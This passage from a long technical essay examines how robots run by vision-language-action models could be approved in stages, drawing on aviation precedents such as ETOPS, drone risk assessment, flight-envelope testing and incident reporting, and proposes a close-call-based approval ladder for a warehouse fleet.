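Such limits would have been useful for MCAS. If Boeing had agreed that any increase above 0.6 degrees required a new hazard assessment, the step to 2.5 degrees would have triggered one, even if Boeing thought the change was unimportant. But limiting the amount or type of training data doesn't constrain a robot the way limiting the tailplane's movement constrains what software can do to an aeroplane, because a few recordings of totes can change how the robot behaves near people. The plan therefore depends almost entirely on its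 tests. It makes approval quicker and prevents the company from lowering the pass mark after a bad result, but it adds no evidence about rare failures. Somebody also has to check that tests from January still match conditions in the warehouse in December.

### Keep the safety layer fixed

The remaining option is to leave the gate, its sensors and the brakes unchanged and let the VLA change freely. Ordinary change-impact analysis then works again, because the company can show that the gate's software is identical and that the VLA can still reach the motors only through the gate. The proof by Wan and colleagues supports this for any model, provided the gate's information about its surroundings is reliable however the model moves the robot.

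An update can easily break that condition. If a new VLA takes a shorter route close to the racks, the scanners may see less of the next aisle, and sensor tests along the old routes no longer apply. An update can also undermine the safety case of a company that relied on multiplying two modest numbers, the VLA's rate of dangerous actions and the monitor's failure rate. If the new VLA is dangerous once in 10 hours instead of once in 100, the fleet has 20 unprotected dangerous actions a year instead of two, even though the monitor hasn't changed. The company should therefore measure how often each new version triggers the gate.

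The gate also doesn't prove that the robot will avoid harms such as the badly placed tote, so the company still needs regression tests for those, preferably under a pre-agreed plan. I would combine the three cheaper methods this way and save full re-approval for changes that make the old comparison meaningless, such as a new pretrained model.

How much of the old evidence survives depends on what changes:

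| Change | Evidence that can stay | Evidence the company needs again |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining | Gate software, brakes, and sensor tests that do not depend on the route | Regression tests of the VLA, and a count of how often it triggers the gate |
| New pretrained model | The same, if the connections to the gate are unchanged | All trials of the VLA, including its response to instructions |
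| New gripper | Brake tests, if the weight is similar, and sensor tests, if it blocks no view | Force limits, tests for dropped loads, and all trials that involve gripping |
| New base | Tests of the gate's logic | Stopping distances, stability, sensor positions, and trials of the complete robot |
| New task with the same weights | Evidence about the hardware and the old tasks | Hazard analysis and trials of the new task |

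The last row is the easiest to overlook because no file changes when a worker first asks the robot to hold a ladder, so configuration control does not detect the new task. The company would have to treat the list of permitted tasks as part of the approved design and have ordinary software refuse anything not on it.

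## Can approval be granted in stages and corrected in service?

A company that starts with a short list of permitted tasks will later want to add to it and let its robots work faster and closer to people. An authority could approve this in stages, with each stage depending on the robots' record in the one before. The company could then collect evidence while its robots do useful work, but if the robots are dangerous, workers might be hurt before anyone knows. Aviation has several ways of approving aircraft in stages, and most begin by keeping people out of the way.

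### Test flights and low-risk aircraft

A new aeroplane makes its first flights under an experimental certificate. In the United States, the manufacturer tells the FAA what the flights are for and where they will take place. The aircraft has to stay over open water or thinly populated land with little air traffic, and it cannot carry paying passengers.

Test pilots then fly the aircraft faster, higher and with heavier loads in small steps, which engineers call expanding the flight envelope. One danger is flutter, a vibration that the airflow can amplify until the wing breaks. Engineers calculate the speed at which flutter should begin. The pilot starts well below that speed and shakes the wing, and the engineers measure how quickly the vibration dies away. They move to a slightly higher speed only if the result matches the calculation, and otherwise stop to find out why it doesn't.

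This works because damping usually changes smoothly with speed, so a measurement at 300 knots helps engineers predict the damping at 310. The warehouse company can raise its robots' speed and load in the same way. But it has less reason to expect a VLA to behave predictably from one task to the next, since a few recordings of yellow totes can change how a robot acts around people.

Before approval, the aircraft also flies as it would in normal service. For certain vertical take-off aircraft, such as air taxis, EASA asks for at least 150 hours of these flights, and another 150 for new safety-critical technology or a new type of engine. Even 300 hours without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below about one in 100 hours, so these flights are mainly useful for finding early faults.

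The FAA also uses what it calls a safety continuum, which reflects that society expects the most safety from scheduled passenger flights and accepts more risk from experimental aircraft and drones. On a small drone, development assurance level D may be enough even for a system whose failure could cause a loss of control. The agency wants companies to try AI on experimental aircraft and drones first, because the experience would help it decide what evidence to ask for in aircraft that carry passengers.

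### Drones and the people below them

European authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for drone flights that are too risky for the simplest rules but may not justify a type certificate. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets the target at fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. A drone that loses control once in 10,000 hours and kills someone in one in 100 such cases would be at that limit.

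The operator first works out a ground risk class from the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people below. Measures such as a parachute can lower the class. The class and the risk of hitting another aircraft together determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI. According to EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022), the operator may lose control of the flight at a rate of at most 10⁻¹ per hour at SAIL I, 10⁻² at SAIL II, and so on.

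The table covers one drone, 3 metres across with a top speed of 35 metres per second, flying in airspace with almost no other traffic. It assumes no parachute or similar measure.

| People below | Ground risk class | SAIL | Loss of control allowed per hour | Evidence about the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people involved in the flight | 1 | I | 10⁻¹ | Designer's declaration |
| Under 50 per km² | 4 | III | 10⁻³ | Designer's declaration |
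| Under 500 per km² | 5 | IV | 10⁻⁴ | Design verification report from EASA |
| Under 5,000 per km² | 6 | V | 10⁻⁵ | Type certificate |
| Under 50,000 per km² | 7 | VI | 10⁻⁶ | Type certificate |

An operator can use failure-free flight hours to apply for a higher approval level. In *GM1 Article 11 Annex E*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority asks for 30, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 such hours for the first four SAIL levels, following the rule of three. An operator approved for SAIL II could therefore fly 3,000 hours without losing control and then apply for SAIL III. But the hours count only if they represent the operation, and the method does not cover new operating conditions, which need further tests or analysis.

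Robot regulators could borrow the idea of matching the required evidence to the number of people nearby, but they should not adopt the rate of one death per million hours, which would mean two deaths a year in the warehouse fleet.

### How two engines crossed the ocean

Aviation's best example of approval by measured reliability concerns twin-engine aeroplanes. If one engine fails, the pilots have to reach an airport before the other fails. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) explains that an airline needs special authorisation to fly a twin-engine aeroplane more than 60 minutes' flying time, on one engine, from a suitable airport. Many ocean routes exceed that limit.

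In 1985, according to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader, the FAA raised the limit to 120 minutes, and Trans World Airlines flew a twin-engine Boeing 767 from Boston to Paris under the new rule. The limit rose to 180 minutes in 1988. Defense Daily later reported that the Boeing 777 had approval for 207 minutes on selected routes.

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* ties each step to how often crews have had to shut down an engine in flight. On the usual route to approval, the world fleet with a given combination of airframe and engine must first accumulate 250,000 engine-hours. The FAA then looks at the fleet's average shutdown rate over the past 12 months.

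If r is the shutdown rate per engine-hour, d is the diversion time in hours, and the engines fail independently, the chance of losing both is at most about 2r × r × d per flight hour. Here 2r is the rate at which either engine fails, and r × d is the chance that the other fails during the diversion. The last column applies this formula.

| Longest diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Loss of both engines per flight hour |
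|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Over 180 minutes (here 240) | 0.01 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Halving the shutdown rate cuts the risk by three quarters, while doubling the diversion time only doubles it, so aircraft with more reliable engines can safely fly much further from land. A manufacturer that seeks approval for 120-minute diversions with a shutdown rate above 0.02 must also list corrective actions that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

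Single-engine shutdowns are common enough to measure, whereas losing both engines is far too rare. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, the 250,000 hours would include about five shutdowns. Most of these end with a safe landing, so the FAA can learn from them without waiting for crashes. The manufacturer has to investigate each shutdown and show that its correction works, though it can skip some of this if the cause can't be found or the rate is already low enough.

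Twin-engine airliners approved for routes far from an airport must stay reliable after approval. The federal rules reproduced by CustomsMobile require the world fleet to have no more than 0.02 in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for routes up to 180 minutes from an airport, and no more than 0.01 for routes beyond that. Even when the design is approved, each airline needs its own permission to fly these routes. For robots, that would mean approving the machine once and each warehouse separately.

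Manufacturers can also get approval before an aeroplane enters service. They must correct relevant problems from their earlier models, run the complete propulsion system then take it apart, and fly the longest diversions on one engine. A mixed approach combines most of this with 15,000 engine-hours.

These aeroplanes had to meet all the ordinary airworthiness rules before they could carry passengers, and their measured reliability only extended where they were allowed to fly. A robot controlled by a VLA has no equivalent of an airworthiness certificate, so the early stages of approval have to provide more of the evidence that it is safe.

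### What a clean record can add

Suppose the warehouse company's safety case convinces an assessor that there is a 90% chance the robots seriously injure people at a rate of at most 10⁻⁷ per hour. The limit is 10⁻⁶ per hour. The assessor sees a 10% chance that the rate is above 10⁻⁷, but has no opinion about how far above.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation would need a probability for every possible rate, and few people could justify one. Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. It uses only what the assessor can defend, and fills in the rest in the least favourable way. Here that means assuming that good robots have a rate of exactly 10⁻⁷, and that bad ones are just over the limit, where they have the best chance of going unnoticed. After T hours without a serious injury, the assessor's confidence that the robots meet the limit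 should then be at least

0.9 × e^(−10⁻⁷T) / [0.9 × e^(−10⁻⁷T) + 0.1 × e^(−10⁻⁶T)]

After 1 million hours, the assessor's confidence is 0.814 / (0.814 + 0.037), or 96%. Testing alone would need 3 million hours to reach 95%. If the assessor had started at 50% instead of 90%, reaching 95% would take 3.3 million hours, so early service saves time only for a company that already has a good argument.

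By the same reasoning, the first stage is the most dangerous. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the risk is practically zero. If the assessor is wrong, the robot could at worst be one that injures someone almost at once, so the chance of an injury in the first stage could be as high as 10%. After one stage without an injury, the chance of one in a second stage of the same length is at most 2.6%, because a very dangerous robot would probably have hurt someone already.

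The first stage should therefore happen where the robots can't injure anyone. But the calculation assumes that conditions are the same in both stages, and the company wants to move its robots from behind the fence to among workers, so it has to imitate those later conditions as closely as it can in the first stage.

### What people have proposed for robots

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, consider it impractical to prove that a complex robot is safe in every situation. They would have developers prove a limit on the average risk instead:

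E[f(x)] < θ

Here x is a scenario drawn from those the robot will meet, and f(x) is 1 if the robot fails in it and 0 otherwise. Developers start with a threshold θ that they can prove the robot meets, and lower it as the robot improves. Where people might react to the robot unexpectedly, developers assume the worst reasonable reaction.

This describes well what a staged approval should achieve, but proving it still requires knowing how often each scenario occurs, including the rare ones. The thresholds also need care. He and colleagues mention a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per item as a level for deploying robots that handle objects. For the warehouse fleet, which moves 60 million totes a year, that would allow 6,000 failures a year, which might be tolerable for dropped boxes but not for injuries.

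Several proposals come from medicine, where hospitals already introduce new treatments in stages. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) argues that how much a robot may do should depend on both its competence and whether people could recover from its likely failures. This means asking whether someone would notice the failure, whether anyone could interrupt it, whether doctors could reverse or treat the harm, and whether the consequences would stay limited. If an action fails these tests, the hospital would restrict, redesign or prohibit it.

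This test works well on the warehouse robot. If the robot drives towards a worker too fast, the gate can stop it. If it leaves a tote over the edge of a high shelf, people may not notice for an hour, and nobody can stop the tote once it starts to fall. The company should therefore allow driving near people before it allows stacking on high shelves, even if the robot is equally good at both. Liu and Liu acknowledge that their framework still needs testing in practice.

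Nandi (2026), in *Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots*, reports on *Foundation model-enabled healthcare robots*, a paper in *npj Health Systems*. The paper proposes six safety gates and recommends safety checks throughout a robot's life. It would require encryption, access controls and activity logs, and calls for testers to try to trick the model with misleading text, pictures and sounds. It also recommends runtime assurance.

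The clearest medical example so far is SRT-H, a robot that clipped and cut by itself during gallbladder removals. It succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders it was tested on, outside the body. That result would still be compatible with a failure rate of 31%, so approval to move from pig organs to patients would need far more evidence.

Other proposals start with jobs where mistakes matter less. Kernbach, Brat, Topol and colleagues would begin with laboratory tests and simulation, according to Humanoid Guide's summary of their paper, *Framework puts humanoid operating room robots in support roles*. Humanoids would then stock supplies and help prepare operating rooms under close supervision. *Retired medical simulation manikins as a development platform for physically assistive robots* describes four stages, from conversation to physical assistance. Each stage has entry requirements and measurable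 exit criteria, and an independent team decides whether a robot may advance. A hospital can stop at whichever stage meets its needs.

*Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists from the car and robot industries agreed at a 2026 engineering congress that readiness for deployment should be a separate milestone from a successful prototype. That does not settle what evidence each milestone should require. For twin-engine aeroplanes, the evidence is the rate of engine shutdowns, and robots need a similar event to count.

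### A ladder for the warehouse

Close calls are a good candidate for the event to count. Ceiling scanners, separate from those on the robots, could record a close call whenever a robot comes nearer to a person than its stopping distance and the gate has not reacted. Like an engine shutdown, a close call is serious but usually hurts nobody, so the company can count close calls without waiting for injuries.

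The numbers below are invented, but they fit the limit of 10⁻⁶ serious injuries per robot-hour.

| Rung | Evidence needed to enter | Limits | When to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced area | Hazard analysis; verified gate software; tests of brakes and sensors | 20 robots; moving dummies instead of people; opening the fence cuts the power | Any close call with a dummy stops the trial until engineers find the cause |
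| Supervised aisle | 10,000 robot-hours in the fenced area without a close call | 50 robots at up to 0.3 m/s; trained volunteers only; a supervisor with a stop button; no tote above waist height | Any close call or injury sends the robots back behind the fence |
| Shared floor | 100,000 robot-hours in the aisle without a close call; agreement from an independent assessor | Up to 1,000 robots; speed rises in steps to 1.2 m/s; only listed tasks | Eleven close calls in a month, or any serious injury, sends the robots back to the aisle's speed and supervision |

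The stage in the fenced area lasts three months. By the rule of three, 10,000 hours without a close call put the rate below 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. That limit would still allow 30 close calls during the 100,000 hours in the aisle, so the aisle has a low speed limit and a supervisor.

The aisle stage takes a year and lowers the upper limit on the rate of close calls to 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If no more than one close call in 30 seriously injures someone, the injury rate is then below 10⁻⁶ per hour. Counting close calls cuts the testing needed from 3 million hours to 100,000, but this depends on the one-in-30 figure, which the company has to defend with measurements of speed, weight and braking. The company also can't assume that a record at 0.3 metres per second holds at 1.2, so it should raise the speed gradually and check the number of close calls at each step, as test pilots do.

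On the shared floor, the full fleet works about 167,000 hours a month and would have about five close calls in that time at the highest acceptable rate. At that rate, eleven or more would occur by chance in only 1.4% of months, so the rule would send the robots back if there were eleven or more in a month. If the true rate tripled, the rule would send them back within a month 88% of the time. A serious injury should trigger the rule immediately. Most of the fleet shares one VLA, so a mistake made in one warehouse could probably happen in all of them. The robots would return only after someone outside the company had confirmed the cause and the correction.

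The ladder doesn't measure harms that close calls cannot predict. Before the company allows high shelves, it needs a separate count of badly placed totes, which it could get by checking the shelves every night.

### Who hears about it when something goes wrong

A rule for returning to an earlier stage of approval works only if someone learns about the failures. In the European Union, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have to report certain occurrences within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. The authority can then learn about dangers that don't show up in accident counts.

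People also need to be able to admit mistakes. In the United States, NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for the FAA and removes the reporters' names. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA usually imposes no penalty, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. NASA is a good choice to run the system because it cannot punish pilots.

When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes independently of the FAA. It does not seek to fine anyone, and it can criticise the FAA for approving the design. The FAA can then issue a legally binding airworthiness directive, and nobody may fly an affected aircraft without complying with it.

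Even this system can fail if people misjudge the correction. After the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the FAA issued a directive with instructions for pilots on handling the fault, but left the software unchanged. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, but the aircraft kept flying. The second crash came four months after the directive. The warehouse company should therefore take its robots off the shared floor before looking for a correction.

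Only parts of this system exist for robots. American employers must report a worker's death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24. But the employer makes the report, not the robot's manufacturer, and does not have to report close calls or identify the version of the VLA. If a robot drops a tote on someone in one warehouse, operators of other warehouses that use the same model may never find out. Li and colleagues note that companies are unsure what they have to report and what duties they have after deployment.

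Self-driving cars are a more useful precedent. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, and it can order recalls. A robot authority could ask companies to report accidents, along with close calls, the total hours their robots have operated and the model version.

### What anyone knows about humanoid accidents

Without such reports, the public learns about accidents mainly from videos and lawsuits. In February 2025, a humanoid robot made by Unitree lurched towards spectators at a festival in China. In November 2025, CNBC reported that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, had sued the company, alleging that it dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a skull. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

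Humanoid Guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report from July 2026. One robot danced out of control in a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Manufacturers told the newspaper that they knew of no deaths or serious injuries caused by humanoids.

That is good news but weak evidence of safety. Manufacturers may not hear about every injury, and nobody publishes how many hours humanoids have worked among people. If the total were 30,000 hours, a record with no serious injuries would only show that the rate was below 10⁻⁴ per hour. Humanoids also worked many of their hours away from people. The *Journal* found Agility's robots working inside a Plexiglas cage at a car parts factory, which is the first rung of the ladder.

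Some humanoids now weigh nearly 90 kilograms, so the outcome for the child in China could have been much worse. The performance skipped the early stages. It put a robot that might fall or kick next to people who had not been trained, could not stop it, and probably did not know they were taking part in a test.

### Bystanders did not agree to be test subjects

SORA treats people who take part in a flight differently from people who happen to be underneath. EASA says participants should give explicit, informed consent, while the target of one death per million hours applies to everyone else. Experimental aircraft likewise stay away from the public because passers-by cannot weigh the risk.

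Warehouse workers are somewhere in between, since a worker who might lose shifts by refusing has not really consented. The company should pay volunteers the same as other staff, tell them about every close call, and let them leave the aisle without a penalty. It should also keep visitors and delivery drivers out until the robots reach the shared floor. By then, the risk should be low enough to be acceptable without anyone's consent, and preferably lower than the risk from the forklifts the robots replace.

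This objection is much stronger in homes, because a robot there may meet people who cannot agree to test it, such as a two-year-old or a neighbour who comes to the door. A household robot would have to spend its early stages in test homes with adult volunteers, and would need something like the warehouse's gate before it met a child.

### A new version has no record

A newly retrained VLA has not yet worked any hours. If every monthly version had to repeat the 100,000 hours in the aisle, the first 50 robots would need another year. The whole fleet could finish in 18 days, but it would have to run at reduced speed for more than half of every month. Updating once a quarter would be more practical.

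The company can also keep some of the evidence from the old version. For twin-engine aeroplanes, the FAA may accept fewer than 250,000 hours if the manufacturer has experience with another aircraft, but a significant part of the hours must come from the new combination of airframe and engine. The warehouse robots' brakes and gate stay the same, so a new version that passes the regression tests could start in the aisle instead of behind the fence. It could also move to the next stage sooner if it triggers the gate no more often than the old version did. The pre-agreed change plan should specify how much sooner.

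### Honest companies would pay for their honesty

Under this staged approval, every close call the company reports may add weeks of work. A manager who has promised a customer 1,000 robots by spring therefore has an obvious reason to record the eleventh close call as a sensor fault.

In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise's first reports to the federal regulator left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits. Because crash reporting was mandatory, the omission was also punishable, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports.

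Airlines have the same temptation, but an engine shutdown is hard to hide because the pilots, the mechanics and the engine maker all know about it. Close calls in a private warehouse have fewer witnesses. The ceiling scanners should send their records straight to the authority or the independent assessor, so that nobody at the company decides which close calls count. Liu and Liu also want robots to keep records detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct what happened, with more detail where the risk is higher.

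Workers also need a way to report what the scanners miss, such as a badly placed tote or a colleague who has taped over a sensor. Their reports should go to someone who cannot fire them. The authority could slow the robots down for a few weeks after a reported close call but withdraw approval altogether if one was hidden, so that hiding a close call would carry a much greater risk than reporting it.
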